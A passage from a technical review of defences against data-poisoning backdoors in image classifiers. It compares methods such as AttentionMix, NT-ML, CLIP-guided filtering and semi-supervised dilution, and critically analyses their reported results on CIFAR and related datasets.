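Reducing the weight of wrong labels can be enough to counter the backdoor if some poisoned images get correct labels. Suppose the Beneficiary network relabels three-quarters of the poisoned images "airplane", in line with WaNet's 75.33% success rate, and labels the rest correctly. With the weights from the table, the wrong labels contribute 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015 per image on average, and the correct ones contribute 0.25 × 0.99 ≈ 0.25, about 16 times as much. Most of the training on triggered images then works against the backdoor, and as the backdoor weakens, more of these images get correct pseudo-labels. This would explain how a network that is still badly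 compromised after 100 epochs can end up with almost no backdoor.

### Clean images that lose their labels

Zhu and colleagues expect the Victim network to be wrong about most clean images, which would leave their labels nearly intact. Their diagram shows the network giving a clean image probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 for three classes, with 0.1 for the true one. But that prediction has high entropy, so the image would be in the credible set. If the entropy values span the full range, the network must give some class a probability of at least 83% for a CIFAR-10 image to fall below the 0.2 threshold and count as suspicious.

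A suspicious image keeps most of its label only when the two networks disagree about it; if they agree, it keeps at most 17%. The Victim network trains on the suspicious images with their given labels. Those labels are correct for the clean images, so the network should often classify these images correctly. When the Beneficiary network does too, suppression removes most of a correct label. The method may therefore recover fewer of the clean images in the suspicious set than its design suggests.

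Results on unpoisoned data fit this inference. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, a later paper by three of the method's four inventors, a small network reached 91.19% accuracy when trained normally on clean CIFAR-10 and 84.37% when trained on the same data with the Victim and Beneficiary method. Accuracy with the method was higher, at 88.28%, when BadNets had poisoned a tenth of the data. Without a trigger to learn, the Victim network can only learn ordinary images, and the better it learns them, the more correct labels it suppresses.

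The filter also cannot identify a data set as clean, because rescaling always assigns 0 to the image with the lowest entropy. Some images therefore fall below the threshold even if nobody has tampered with the data.

With ResNet-18, Zhao and Wressnegger measured a drop in accuracy on clean data of only half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 but almost six points on a set of German traffic signs. The method also slows training. In the follow-up paper's tests, it took 7,750 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,052 for normal training.

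### Suppression in a clean-label attack

Relabelling can turn a poisoned frog mislabelled "airplane" into a counterexample to the backdoor, but it cannot do this for an airplane poisoned by a clean-label attack, because even a perfect pseudo-label for that image is still "airplane".

Suppression can still help. If the Victim network has learned the trigger and assigns "airplane" a probability of 0.98, the label's weight falls to 0.02 and the image has almost no effect on training. The Beneficiary network then gets little training signal linking the trigger to airplanes. If the attacker has poisoned 500 of the 5,000 airplane images, losing them should not matter much, because 4,500 clean ones remain.

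This protection depends on the Victim network responding mainly to the trigger. If the network has learned to recognise airplanes in general, suppression also removes labels from clean airplanes. A poisoned airplane keeps most of its label if the network has not learned the trigger. This second failure seems more likely with SIG than with the other attacks, because networks learn its stripes slowly. The method still reduced SIG's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.17%, but SIG was also much weaker than the other attacks to begin with.

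### Suppressing and mixing the same label

The last stage also suppresses the labels of credible images, because some poisoned images may remain among them. These labels should keep more weight, since the Victim network is less confident about images that pass the filter. AttentionMix then mixes the images and their suppressed labels in pairs.

In this case suppression can change the lesson as well as its weight. Suppose a poisoned frog labelled "airplane" has passed the filter, and AttentionMix pairs it with a clean ship. Without suppression, a typical mixed label might be 0.6 airplane and 0.4 ship. If the Victim network gives the poisoned image 0.7 for "airplane" and the clean one 0.1 for "ship", suppression leaves 0.3 and 0.9. The mixed label is then:

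airplane: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

ship: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The loss is now lowest when the network gives "ship" twice the probability of "airplane". AttentionMix alone could not have made "ship" the more probable label. Suppression therefore makes up for one of AttentionMix's main weaknesses, but only if the Victim network has at least partly learned the trigger.

The two operations use soft labels for different purposes. AttentionMix, like mixup and CutMix, softens labels to reflect how much of each image a mixture contains. It does not check the original labels, so a false "airplane" label becomes a weaker false label. Suppression instead uses a second network's prediction to estimate how reliable a label is. This can counteract a false label, but it can also damage a correct one when the second network is right for ordinary reasons.

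Zhao and Wressnegger use soft labels to improve the filter itself. After each epoch of selection, they train their network again on images with above-average entropy, using label smoothing. With ten classes and their smoothing setting, the labelled class gets a probability of 0.19 and each of the others gets 0.09. This keeps the network's predictions uncertain for clean images that are hard to learn and widens the entropy gap between these images and poisoned ones.

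After 40 such epochs, they train a new network on the images with the highest average entropy, using ordinary hard labels. Starting from a poisoning rate of 5%, their selections kept about 55% of CIFAR-10 and contained at most 0.54% poisoned images on average. The worst of these selections would contain about 150 poisoned images among 28,000. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they don't try to recover the rejected images, so they don't have to relabel them.

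### NT-ML and the second-ranked class

Another way to correct a label is to use the other classes to which a network assigns a relatively high probability. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, trained a network normally on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and found that its predictions for images with a trigger still contained information about the true class. For example, a dog image with the trigger was classified as "truck", the target label, but "dog" had a much higher probability than the remaining classes. With BadNets, the true class was among the two highest-ranked classes for more than 80% of poisoned images.

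NT-ML uses this knowledge to retrain a second network of the same design. For each training image, it takes the first network's probabilities, removes the class named by the given label and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The defender does not need to know which label the attacker chose. Suppose the first network gives a poisoned image of a dog 97% for "truck", 2% for "dog" and 1% for everything else. NT-ML removes "truck" and rescales the rest, so "dog" gets two-thirds of the new label. Suppression would have left this image with a weak "truck" label, whereas NT-ML gives it full weight and a label that favours the correct class.

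Retraining lowered average accuracy by only 1.49 percentage points, even though this rule can give clean images the wrong label. If the network gives a clean image of a dog 97% for "dog" and 2% for "cat", the new label is mostly "cat". However, the loss compares only the nine remaining classes, so it does not directly lower the network's output for "dog". This also limits the defence, because the loss does not directly lower the output for "truck" when the image contains a trigger.

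Retraining alone left most backdoors in place. NT-ML adds a second step, in which the original and retrained networks both learn from the correct labels of a small set of trusted images. The retrained network also learns from the original network's predictions, and the original network also learns from the retrained network's internal features. The defender keeps the retrained network.

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 trusted images, or 5% of the training set. BPP slightly reduces the range of colours in an image. Narcissus is a clean-label attack with a hard-to-see trigger. Refool uses reflections as triggers, and the table shows results for its clean-label version. The fine-tuning column gives the results of only fine-tuning the poisoned network on the same number of trusted images.

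| Attack | Labels | No defence | Retraining alone | Fine-tuning alone | Full NT-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | wrong | 97.89% | 91.17% | 3.64% | 1.84% |
| WaNet | wrong | 92.34% | 85.40% | 0.86% | 0.89% |
| BPP | wrong | 99.22% | 96.67% | 2.22% | 2.57% |
| Label-consistent | correct | 99.97% | 45.89% | 54.37% | 1.92% |
| Refool | correct | 90.69% | 78.82% | 3.92% | 3.62% |
| Narcissus | correct | 86.48% | 71.92% | 14.11% | 8.96% |
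| Average | | 94.43% | 78.31% | 13.19% | 3.30% |

Most of the protection comes from the trusted images. Fine-tuning alone nearly matches NT-ML against BadNets, WaNet, BPP and Refool. The two differ greatly only against the label-consistent attack, which is also the one that retraining alone weakened most. In that attack the given label is already correct, so the true class cannot be the second choice. Huo and Wolter attribute the effect to removing the target label, which stops the network from strengthening the link between that label and the trigger. Their heat maps support this. Before retraining, the network recognised a poisoned truck entirely by its trigger, and afterwards it relied more on the truck's body.

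NT-ML also preserved accuracy better than fine-tuning (88.02% against 84.39%), though the undefended network had 91.12%. Disabling a backdoor did not always restore correct classification. Under Refool, the final network classified only 43.67% of triggered images correctly.

Huo and Wolter tested NT-ML with sets of trusted images ranging in size from 1% to 10% of the training data. Its advantage over five other defences was clearest at 1%, or 500 images, and narrowed as the set grew. They leave a version that needs no trusted images to future work. Without such images, a defender can only use the retraining step, after which BadNets still succeeded on 91% of triggered images.

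## Does attention-guided mixing beat generic augmentation?

Zhu and colleagues compared AttentionMix with mixup, CutMix and Attentive CutMix by using each in turn in the Victim and Beneficiary method. This appears to be the only published test that compares AttentionMix directly with other augmentations. AttentionMix did far better than the other three against stealthy attacks and about as well as CutMix against other attacks. However, the results table seems to contain a copying error, which leaves only one reliable comparison on a stealthy attack. The later steps of Victim and Beneficiary also provide much of the protection.

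### Four augmentations in one training method

The experiment used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives the attack success rates at the end of training.

| Augmentation | BadNets | Blend | Label-consistent | Dynamic | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 99.76% | 96.93% | 95.18% | 95.84% |
| mixup | 0.27% | 3.49% | 20.03% | 42.10% | 42.10% |
| CutMix | 0.40% | 1.07% | 1.16% | 53.23% | 53.23% |
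| Attentive CutMix | 0.40% | 4.62% | 2.97% | 13.38% | 13.88% |
| AttentionMix | 0.62% | 0.63% | 1.01% | 1.13% | 0.54% |

Against BadNets, mixup and CutMix had slightly lower attack success rates than AttentionMix. The network assigned the target label to about 24 of the 9,000 triggered test images with mixup, 36 with CutMix and 56 with AttentionMix. A clean network would do the same for about 60, so none of the augmentations left a detectable backdoor.

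CutMix also nearly ties with AttentionMix against the label-consistent attack, with a gap of about 14 images, and comes close against Blend. Mixup does worse against both attacks. A defender who expected only these three attacks would have little reason to prefer AttentionMix to CutMix.

AttentionMix has no consistent advantage in benign accuracy either. Attentive CutMix was the most accurate of the four against BadNets, Blend and the label-consistent attack, beating AttentionMix by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points.

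### Repeated figures for WaNet and Dynamic

AttentionMix has a large advantage only in the last two columns, where the results for the other augmentations are identical except for one digit in the success rates for Attentive CutMix (13.38% and 13.88%). Benign accuracy, which the table above leaves out, is also the same under both attacks: 92.97% with mixup, 91.40% with CutMix and 93.09% with Attentive CutMix.

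Separate experiments would hardly ever produce this pattern, because each accuracy figure is a count out of 10,000 images and WaNet and Dynamic work quite differently. The figures for AttentionMix and the undefended network do differ between the two attacks. The most likely explanation is that someone copied one column into the other by mistake. Zhu and colleagues report the same figures in the conference paper and the preprint, although one formula differs between the two.

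Neither version indicates which column is the original. If the figures belong to WaNet, AttentionMix beat the other methods against a trigger that people can hardly see. If they belong to Dynamic, it beat them against a visible trigger that differs in every image, and the experiment would include no valid comparison for WaNet, the only one of the five attacks with a truly invisible trigger. The closest substitute would then be Blend, whose trigger is faint, and CutMix did almost as well as AttentionMix against that attack.

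### Attention as an explanation

In the one reliable comparison on a stealthy attack, both attention-guided methods did better than both generic ones. The attack succeeded about 13% of the time against Attentive CutMix, compared with 42% against mixup and 53% against CutMix. This is some evidence that attention helps.

The other attacks do not show the same pattern. CutMix, which places its boxes at random, did better than Attentive CutMix against Blend and the label-consistent attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Attentive CutMix falls short because pasting a region can carry a whole trigger into another image. But that risk is greatest with a small trigger such as the BadNets square, and Attentive CutMix worked well against BadNets. Its worst result among the three easier attacks was against Blend, whose cartoon is too large to fit in the pasted region.

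Relabelling in the final stage of training may also magnify small differences between augmentations, because it tends to erase a weak backdoor but may let a somewhat stronger one survive.

### How much of the protection comes from mixing

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues started with an undefended network and added the parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the attack success rate after each addition.

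| Attack | No defence | Filter only | AttentionMix added | Relabelling added | Suppression of suspicious labels added | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 10.01% | 0.42% | 1.21% | 1.00% | 0.62% |
| Blend | 99.76% | 76.70% | 1.42% | 1.52% | 0.73% | 0.63% |
| Label-consistent | 96.93% | 2.70% | 2.09% | 3.29% | 1.06% | 1.01% |
| WaNet | 95.84% | 90.97% | 25.16% | 1.23% | 0.61% | 0.54% |
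| Dynamic | 95.18% | 93.04% | 50.01% | 28.79% | 1.43% | 1.13% |

AttentionMix made its largest difference against Blend, where it cut the attack's success rate from 76.70% to 1.42%. Blend's trigger is a cartoon that covers the whole picture, so an attention map cannot single it out. The result fits better with the idea that AttentionMix works by mixing images strongly and consistently, wherever the trigger is.

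Zhu and colleagues attribute the good results of all four augmentations against BadNets and Blend to the filter, which they say catches most of the poisoned images. This can only partly explain the Blend results. With the filter alone, Blend still succeeded three times out of four, so enough poisoned images got through to plant a strong backdoor. Either the augmentation or the later steps must have removed it.

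Against the label-consistent attack, the filter accounted for nearly all of the drop in success rate, and AttentionMix lowered it by only 0.61 percentage points. Replacing AttentionMix with mixup in the full method gave a success rate of 20.03%, much higher than with the filter and no mixing. Mixup may have made this backdoor easier to learn, or that run may have gone badly.

AttentionMix weakened both WaNet and Dynamic, but WaNet still succeeded on a quarter of triggered images and Dynamic on half. Relabelling removed most of WaNet's remaining success but left Dynamic's success rate at 28.79%. Only suppressing the labels of suspicious images brought Dynamic's rate close to 1%. Suppressing the credible images' labels as well made little further difference.

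### Two results for the same stage

The paper's appendix lists attack success after stage two, before relabelling, when the Beneficiary network has trained only on filtered images mixed by AttentionMix. These figures should match the "AttentionMix added" column above, but for most attacks they do not.

| Attack | Success rate in the step-by-step experiment | Success rate after stage two | Accuracy in the step-by-step experiment | Accuracy after stage two |
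|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.42% | 1.94% | 92.27% | 89.87% |
| Blend | 1.42% | 4.94% | 92.72% | 90.03% |
| Label-consistent | 2.09% | 1.71% | 93.09% | 91.69% |
| WaNet | 25.16% | 75.33% | 91.58% | 91.46% |
| Dynamic | 50.01% | 76.34% | 93.08% | 90.03% |

Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The networks in the step-by-step experiment may have trained for longer. Stage two ends after 100 of the 200 epochs, and a network that continued to the end with smaller weight updates would normally gain accuracy. The filter would also have more time to catch poisoned images. But longer training does not explain the WaNet results well, because WaNet shows the largest gap in attack success and almost no gap in accuracy. The difference could also come from variation between runs.

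In the appendix results, the filter and AttentionMix together lowered WaNet's success rate by about 20 percentage points, and relabelling and suppression lowered it by another 75. For Dynamic, the reductions were 19 and 75 points. AttentionMix produced a considerably larger reduction in the step-by-step experiment. In both sets of results, a defender who stopped after AttentionMix would have a badly compromised network.

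### Hard to see or hard to learn

WaNet and Dynamic were the only attacks on CIFAR-10 that remained strong after stage two. Both are stealthy, and both also add correctly labelled decoys to the training data. WaNet's decoys have altered warps, and Dynamic's have mismatched triggers. These decoys make the trigger harder to learn, so the Victim network is less confident about poisoned images and the filter misses more of them.

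Results on the 12-class ImageNet subset suggest that the decoys matter more than invisibility. There, Zhu and colleagues ran WaNet without decoys and with a stronger warp. The attack succeeded on every triggered image without a defence. After stage two, it succeeded on only 4.55%, compared with 75.33% on CIFAR-10. SIG, which uses faint stripes, also had a low success rate after stage two, at 3.40% on CIFAR-10.

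The two WaNet experiments also differed in image size, filter threshold and number of training images, so they do not isolate the effect of the decoys. Running WaNet on CIFAR-10 with and without decoys would isolate it. Until that is done, AttentionMix's apparent advantage against stealthy attacks could equally be an advantage against attacks that get past this particular filter.

### Missing comparisons

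None of these experiments used AttentionMix without the filter, so a defender cannot tell whether AttentionMix would be worth adding to ordinary training. The effect of CutMix on its own is known for simple patches, because Borgnia and colleagues trained on all the poisoned data with CutMix as the only defence.

No experiment tests the full method with only crops and flips in place of AttentionMix, either. The step-by-step experiment adds relabelling and suppression after AttentionMix, so it does not show whether those two steps could have removed the backdoors without it. The comparison with mixup and CutMix is indirect evidence that they could not, because the stealthy attack still succeeded about half the time with both steps in place. This is the best argument for AttentionMix, but it assumes that mixup and CutMix did no harm themselves, and mixup's result against the label-consistent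 attack casts doubt on that.

Zhu and colleagues report only the final rates for the four augmentations, not the rates at the end of stage two, which would have shown the augmentations' effects before relabelling could magnify them. They also do not give their settings for mixup and CutMix, although the strength of mixup depends heavily on how the mixing coefficient is drawn.

The most serious omission is any measure of variation between runs. In Zhao and Wressnegger's five repeat runs against Dynamic, the complete method averaged 13.85%, almost the same as the single-run figure for Attentive CutMix, but one of the five runs probably failed badly. If one run in five does so, a table with one run per method could easily show a good method failing or a poor one succeeding.

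Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole result. If every augmentation had a one-in-five chance of a bad run, mixup and CutMix would both fail in only 4% of comparisons. But five runs give a very rough estimate of the failure rate. If the true rate were 40%, five runs would include at most one failure about a third of the time, and mixup and CutMix would both fail in 16% of comparisons. AttentionMix probably helped against this attack, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

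### Later tests of the method

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, which has the same first author as the original paper, tested the Victim and Beneficiary method again in 2026. The tests cover the whole method, not AttentionMix alone. They are useful because they include newer attacks, a smaller network and a harder data set.

The smaller network was WRN-16-1, a narrow 16-layer classifier. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the Victim and Beneficiary method reduced the average attack success rate from 93.21% to 9.92%. The reduced rates averaged 2.3% for BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the label-consistent attack and DataFree. The overall average implies a rate of about 17.5% for the other five attacks, which include Dynamic and SIG.

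The method reduced the small network's accuracy on unpoisoned data by almost seven percentage points. In another test in the same paper, which used ResNet-18 on German traffic signs, accuracy fell only from 99.33% to 98.05%. Zhao and Wressnegger had measured a fall of almost six points with the same kind of network and data, so the loss also seems to depend on details of the set-up.

The next table shows attack success rates with ResNet-18. It also includes Trapping and Removing, the defence the 2026 paper proposes. DUBA hides its trigger in both the pixels and the frequency spectrum of the image. PCBA is a clean-label attack from 2025 that also selects which images to poison. A dash means the paper reports no test.

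| Attack | Victim and Beneficiary, CIFAR-10 | Trapping and Removing, CIFAR-10 | Victim and Beneficiary, CIFAR-100 | Trapping and Removing, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.62% | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Blend | 0.53% | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| WaNet | 0.54% | 1.86% | 80.58% | 0.00% |
| Dynamic | 1.13% | 0.76% | – | – |
| DataFree | 0.56% | 0.00% | – | – |
| DUBA | 0.01% | 0.77% | 12.82% | 0.04% |
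| SIG | 0.17% | 0.00% | 3.62% | 0.00% |
| Label-consistent | 0.64% | 0.74% | – | – |
| Narcissus | 25.62% | 0.27% | – | – |
| PCBA | 13.37% | 0.00% | – | – |
| Average | 4.32% | 0.44% | 19.45% | 0.01% |

The first column evidently reuses old figures for BadNets, Dynamic, SIG and the label-consistent attack. The success rates and accuracies for these attacks match the original paper to two decimal places, and the undefended results match too. The column therefore does not confirm that the method works reliably against Dynamic, the attack for which Zhao and Wressnegger found large variation.

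The new entries are less favourable. Narcissus still succeeded on a quarter of triggered images. Because it is a clean-label attack, relabelling provides no counterexamples to the backdoor, so protection depends on the filter, suppression and AttentionMix alone.

On CIFAR-100, the method did little to stop WaNet, one of the two attacks against which AttentionMix had seemed most useful. The attack succeeded 94.29% of the time without a defence and 80.58% of the time with it, while accuracy fell from 74.26% to 67.33%. The cause may be something other than the mixing, such as an entropy threshold that suits ten classes better than CIFAR-100's hundred. Even so, the original WaNet result does not carry over even to another set of small photographs.

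### Trapping the backdoor in a separate branch

Trapping and Removing trains a single network with an added shortcut, a shallow stack of layers that runs from the input image to the final classifier alongside the main network. Like the Victim network, the method relies on the fact that networks learn triggers early. The shortcut learns the trigger, and the defender removes the shortcut after training. The method does not mix or discard any images.

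During training, the network's prediction is a weighted average of the probabilities from the two branches:

P = w_o·P_o + w_h·P_h

w_o = E_o/(E_o + E_h)

w_h = E_h/(E_o + E_h)

Here P_o and E_o are the main branch's probabilities and their entropy, and P_h and E_h are the shortcut's. The less certain branch gets more weight. If the shortcut's entropy is 0.1 and the main branch's is 0.9, the main branch gets 90% of the weight. This gives the main branch a chance to learn clean images that the shortcut learned early.

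The weighting alone would also teach the backdoor to the main branch. From the second epoch onwards, penalties therefore push the two branches to use different features and give different predictions. Once the shortcut has learned to predict "airplane" for triggered images, the main branch has to predict something else. Another penalty keeps the shortcut close to what it learned in the previous epoch, so that it does not lose the trigger. A further penalty pushes each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, which helps keep the main branch from learning the trigger.

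A low attack success rate means only that the model rarely assigns triggered images the attacker's chosen label. Its predictions for those images can still be wrong. In one example, the main branch was given a triggered BadNets image and predicted, with almost complete confidence, a class that was neither the target label nor the true class.

Trapping and Removing takes less time to train than the older Victim and Beneficiary method. With WRN-16-1 on CIFAR-10, training took 1,332 seconds, about a sixth of Victim and Beneficiary's time and 27% longer than ordinary training. Accuracy on unpoisoned data was 90.37%, less than one percentage point below normal.

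AttentionMix uses attention to weaken the trigger, whereas the new method includes an attention layer in its shortcut to help the shortcut learn the trigger faster. Removing this layer raised the attack success rate from 1.33% to 81.41% for WaNet and from 1.06% to 88.08% for Dynamic, while the rate for BadNets and Blend stayed at zero.

The size of the shortcut matters just as much against those two attacks. The standard shortcut for WRN-16-1 has two blocks of layers. WaNet succeeded 81.71% of the time with one block and 80.41% with three. The designers use one block for each point where the main network halves the image's resolution, and they suggest adjusting the number if a new attack requires it. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success, so would not know the shortcut needed adjusting.

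### Checking labels with an outside model

Another alternative uses information from outside the training set. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a publicly available model trained on images paired with text. CLIP can sort images into any list of named classes without further training, and it classifies 89.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly this way.

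The defence starts with a network that has already trained on the poisoned data. For each training image x with label y, it computes two scores of the form:

S = −log p(y | x)

One score uses CLIP's probability for the label, and the other uses the suspicious network's probability after five epochs. A high CLIP score means the label does not suit the picture, as with a frog labelled "airplane". A low score from the suspicious network means it learned the image unusually fast, which can reveal a poisoned image with a correct label.

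The defence treats an image as triggered if it is among the 10% with the highest CLIP scores or the 10% with the lowest scores from the suspicious network. It treats an image as clean if it is outside the top 20% of CLIP scores and outside the bottom 20% of the network's scores. Because these percentages are fixed, the defence always marks at least a tenth of the data as triggered, even if nobody has poisoned it. It then fine-tunes the network to keep its predictions on the clean images, and to stop predicting the given labels on the triggered ones and move towards CLIP's predictions instead.

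Xu and colleagues tested eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 50% for clean-label attacks and 5% for the others. With the defence, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and average accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The final success rate was 0.3% for WaNet and 0.7% for Dynamic. A warp too subtle for people to notice does not help an attacker here, because a model that has never trained on the poisoned data can still detect the false label. The defence added less than three minutes to ordinary training.

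This advantage depends on CLIP, which in effect supplies trusted, if imperfect, labels for the whole training set. The Victim and Beneficiary method does not need such labels. Relying on CLIP is reasonable for photographs of common objects, but it might barely recognise a company's specialised images. On a data set of house-number digits, where CLIP was right only 13.4% of the time, the colour-reduction attack BPP still succeeded on every triggered image, although the defence worked against two other attacks.

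The defence does not need CLIP to be very accurate. When Xu and colleagues added noise until CLIP classified only 11.6% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, the defence still kept the success rate of every tested attack to 5% or less. It also worked when CLIP contained a backdoor triggered by a simple patch.

### Comparing results across studies

Xu and colleagues did not include AttentionMix, mixup or CutMix in their comparison, and it would be unsafe to rank the defences by comparing average attack success rates across the two studies. Both studies tested Anti-Backdoor Learning. Against this defence, WaNet's success rate was 19.93% in the original tests by Zhu and colleagues and 81.2% in those by Xu and colleagues, while Blend's fell from 31.49% to 4.4%. The two groups used different poisoning rates and slightly different networks, and those differences were enough to reverse which attack the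 defence handled better.

Abad and colleagues also found that results depended strongly on the data set and the network, in more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defences. None of the 16 was a mixing defence. On the full ImageNet collection, only one defence kept attack success near zero and accuracy at a useful level. In their survey of 183 defences, over 73% of the evaluations used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were.

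Only AttentionMix's inventors appear to have tested whether it protects better than CutMix. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which also learns a backdoor to remove it, compares its method with four earlier defences that need no clean data, but not with the Victim and Beneficiary method. Zhao and Wressnegger independently tested the complete Victim and Beneficiary method but did not replace AttentionMix with other augmentations.

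## Augmentation when labels are predicted or missing

Mixup, CutMix and AttentionMix weaken a backdoor partly by splitting a false label between two classes. Many networks learn from images without labels, or from labels predicted by another network, so a defender may have no given label to split. Backdoors can still form in both cases. A network with a backdoor predicts the target label for triggered images and passes the backdoor on to any network that trains on its predictions. A trigger can also shape the features a network learns without labels, if the attacker puts it only on images of one class. Abbasi and colleagues describe how classifiers built on such a network can inherit its backdoor.

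### Self-training

In self-training, a network learns from a small labelled set, gives further images pseudo-labels, and then trains on those images. The Beneficiary network does much the same with suspicious images.

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, tested whether self-training removes a backdoor. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as the labelled set and treated the other 40,000 as unlabelled. A tenth of the labelled images had a five-by-five-pixel patch in the lower right corner and a false label. After training on the labelled set, the network assigned the target label to every test image with the patch.

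Retraining on pseudo-labels for clean unlabelled images cut the attack success rate to 0.81%, with little loss of accuracy. But when a tenth of the unlabelled images also had the patch, the rate stayed at 100%. The rate was still 99.98% when the unlabelled images were clean but the network relabelled and reused the original labelled set.

Pal and colleagues altered images before the network labelled them, hoping to damage the trigger enough to change the prediction. They tried rotation, noise, flips, crops, greyscale, colour changes, blur and Cutout on triggered test images from three attacks. The results varied widely, and they concluded that no single transformation defeats every backdoor. For the full experiments, they chose to crop a random half of the image, enlarge it and turn it upside down, a combination that had lowered attack success considerably. This also cut accuracy to about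 20%, so they used it only to relabel the labelled set. The network then trained on the unaltered images with these new labels, and it labelled the rest of the data without alteration.

The table compares this method with plain pseudo-labelling. For the clean-label attack, the poisoned share is a share of the target class.

| Trigger | Unlabelled images | Poisoned share of unlabelled images | Attack success, plain pseudo-labels | Attack success, crop and flip |
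|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 40,000 | 10% | 100% | 75.02% |
| Coloured patch | 40,000 | 10% | 99.98% | 50.90% |
| Grey patch | 40,000 | 1% | 100% | 2.40% |
| Coloured patch | 40,000 | 1% | 100% | 4.98% |
| Clean-label, grey patch | 40,000 | 25% | 98.57% | 44.90% |
| Grey patch | 500,000 | 1% | 99.98% | 14.41% |
| Coloured patch | 500,000 | 1% | 100% | 14.33% |
| Clean-label, grey patch | 500,000 | 5% | 91.19% | 20.61% |

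The number of poisoned images in each set may explain most of these differences. The labelled set contains 1,000 patched images, most of which probably get new labels other than the target. At a 10% poisoning rate, the unlabelled set contains 4,000 patched images, and the network gives nearly all of them the target label. At 1% there are only 400, so the relabelled images outnumber them. In the experiments with 500,000 unlabelled images, all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images formed the labelled set. If a tenth of those had the patch, the two sets had 5,000 patched images each, and the attack success rate was in between.

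The defence lowered accuracy from about 82% to between 70% and 73% on CIFAR-10 alone, and from about 94% to 84% with the larger unlabelled set. When half of a picture is upside down, the network gets many labels wrong, whether or not the picture has a trigger.

A second version gets its first pseudo-labels using SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels to produce similar features for differently altered copies of the same image. Pal and colleagues sorted the labelled images into ten clusters by these features and gave each cluster its most common label. If patched frogs land in a cluster with other frogs, the correct labels outnumber the false ones and the cluster is labelled correctly. The success rate of the grey patch fell to 0.92%, with an accuracy of 71.95%. They tested no other trigger. This attack also suits the method, because the patch appears on images of many classes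 and SimCLR is unlikely to associate it with any one of them.

### Diluting a trigger across all classes

Semi-supervised learning trains a network on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones together. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) assume that the defender has checked the labelled images, so the attacker can poison only the unlabelled ones. The attack is clean-label, so if the target label is "bird", the attacker adds the trigger to images of birds. Once the network can recognise birds, it labels these images "bird" itself and begins to associate the trigger with that label.

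Ordinary augmentation already stops many backdoor attacks on semi-supervised learning. In FixMatch, a common semi-supervised method, the network predicts a label for a slightly altered copy of an image and, if the prediction is confident, is trained to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no added defence, a clean-label version of BadNets succeeded 13.4% of the time and Narcissus 1.3%, but Mosaic succeeded 93.8% of the time and Freq 90.2%. Mosaic and Freq both cover the whole image with a repetitive, noise-like pattern that is barely damaged by cropping the image or blanking out squares.

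Wang and colleagues counter these patterns in three ways. First, they blur every image to smooth out fine detail. Second, they replace pseudo-labels with complementary labels, which name classes that an image does not belong to, such as "not a frog" and "not a truck" for a picture of a bird. They argue that a network can easily learn to link a trigger to one class, but not to the absence of all the others. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, complementary labels lead to the same best classifier as ordinary ones. Any protection from these labels must therefore come from how training proceeds, probably early on, since attack success normally rises steeply in the first 5,000 steps.

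The third part, dilution, begins in a second stage of training. It mixes a trusted labelled image x_l with an unlabelled image x_u that the network classifies confidently:

λ′ = max(λ, 1 − λ)

x̃ = λ′·x_l + (1 − λ′)·x_u

ỹ = λ′·y_l + (1 − λ′)·f(x_u)

Here f(x_u) is the network's own label for the unlabelled image. The formula is the same as mixup's except for λ′, which ensures that the trusted image makes up at least half of the mixture. Suppose λ′ is 0.7, the trusted image shows a horse and the unlabelled one is a poisoned image of a bird. The trigger still covers the whole mixture, at 30% of its strength, but the label is now 70% "horse". In later batches, dilution mixes the same trigger into images of trucks, cats and every other class. CutMix works differently, by producing images of the target class without the trigger.

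The trigger still carries some information. If λ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, λ′ averages 0.75. With ten equally common classes, the average label of a mixture containing the trigger is then 32.5% "bird" and 7.5% for each other class, a ratio of about four to one. With 100 classes, it is 25.75% "bird" and 0.75% for each other class, or about 34 to one. Dilution should therefore work less well with more classes, and it did. The table gives results against Mosaic.

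| Parts used | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.8% | 71.1% |
| Blur | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.2% | 59.4% |
| Complementary labels | 1.2% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| Dilution | 26.7% | 93.9% | 53.8% | 70.4% |
| Blur and complementary labels | 0.4% | 84.1% | 0.3% | 51.3% |
| All three | 2.5% | 93.4% | 3.2% | 65.4% |

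Dilution gives the least protection on its own but barely reduces accuracy. In the full method, it mainly restores accuracy lost to the other two parts. Adding it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than nine percentage points, but also raised attack success by about two.

The full method also reduced Freq's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.7%. Defences designed for labelled data did much worse against Mosaic, which still succeeded 59.8% of the time after Neural Attention Distillation and 92.6% with Anti-Backdoor Learning. Wang and colleagues report that their method lowered average attack success from 84.7% to 1.8%. That average must cover mostly or only Mosaic and Freq, since the other attacks they tested rarely succeeded even without a defence.

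### Finding triggers without labels

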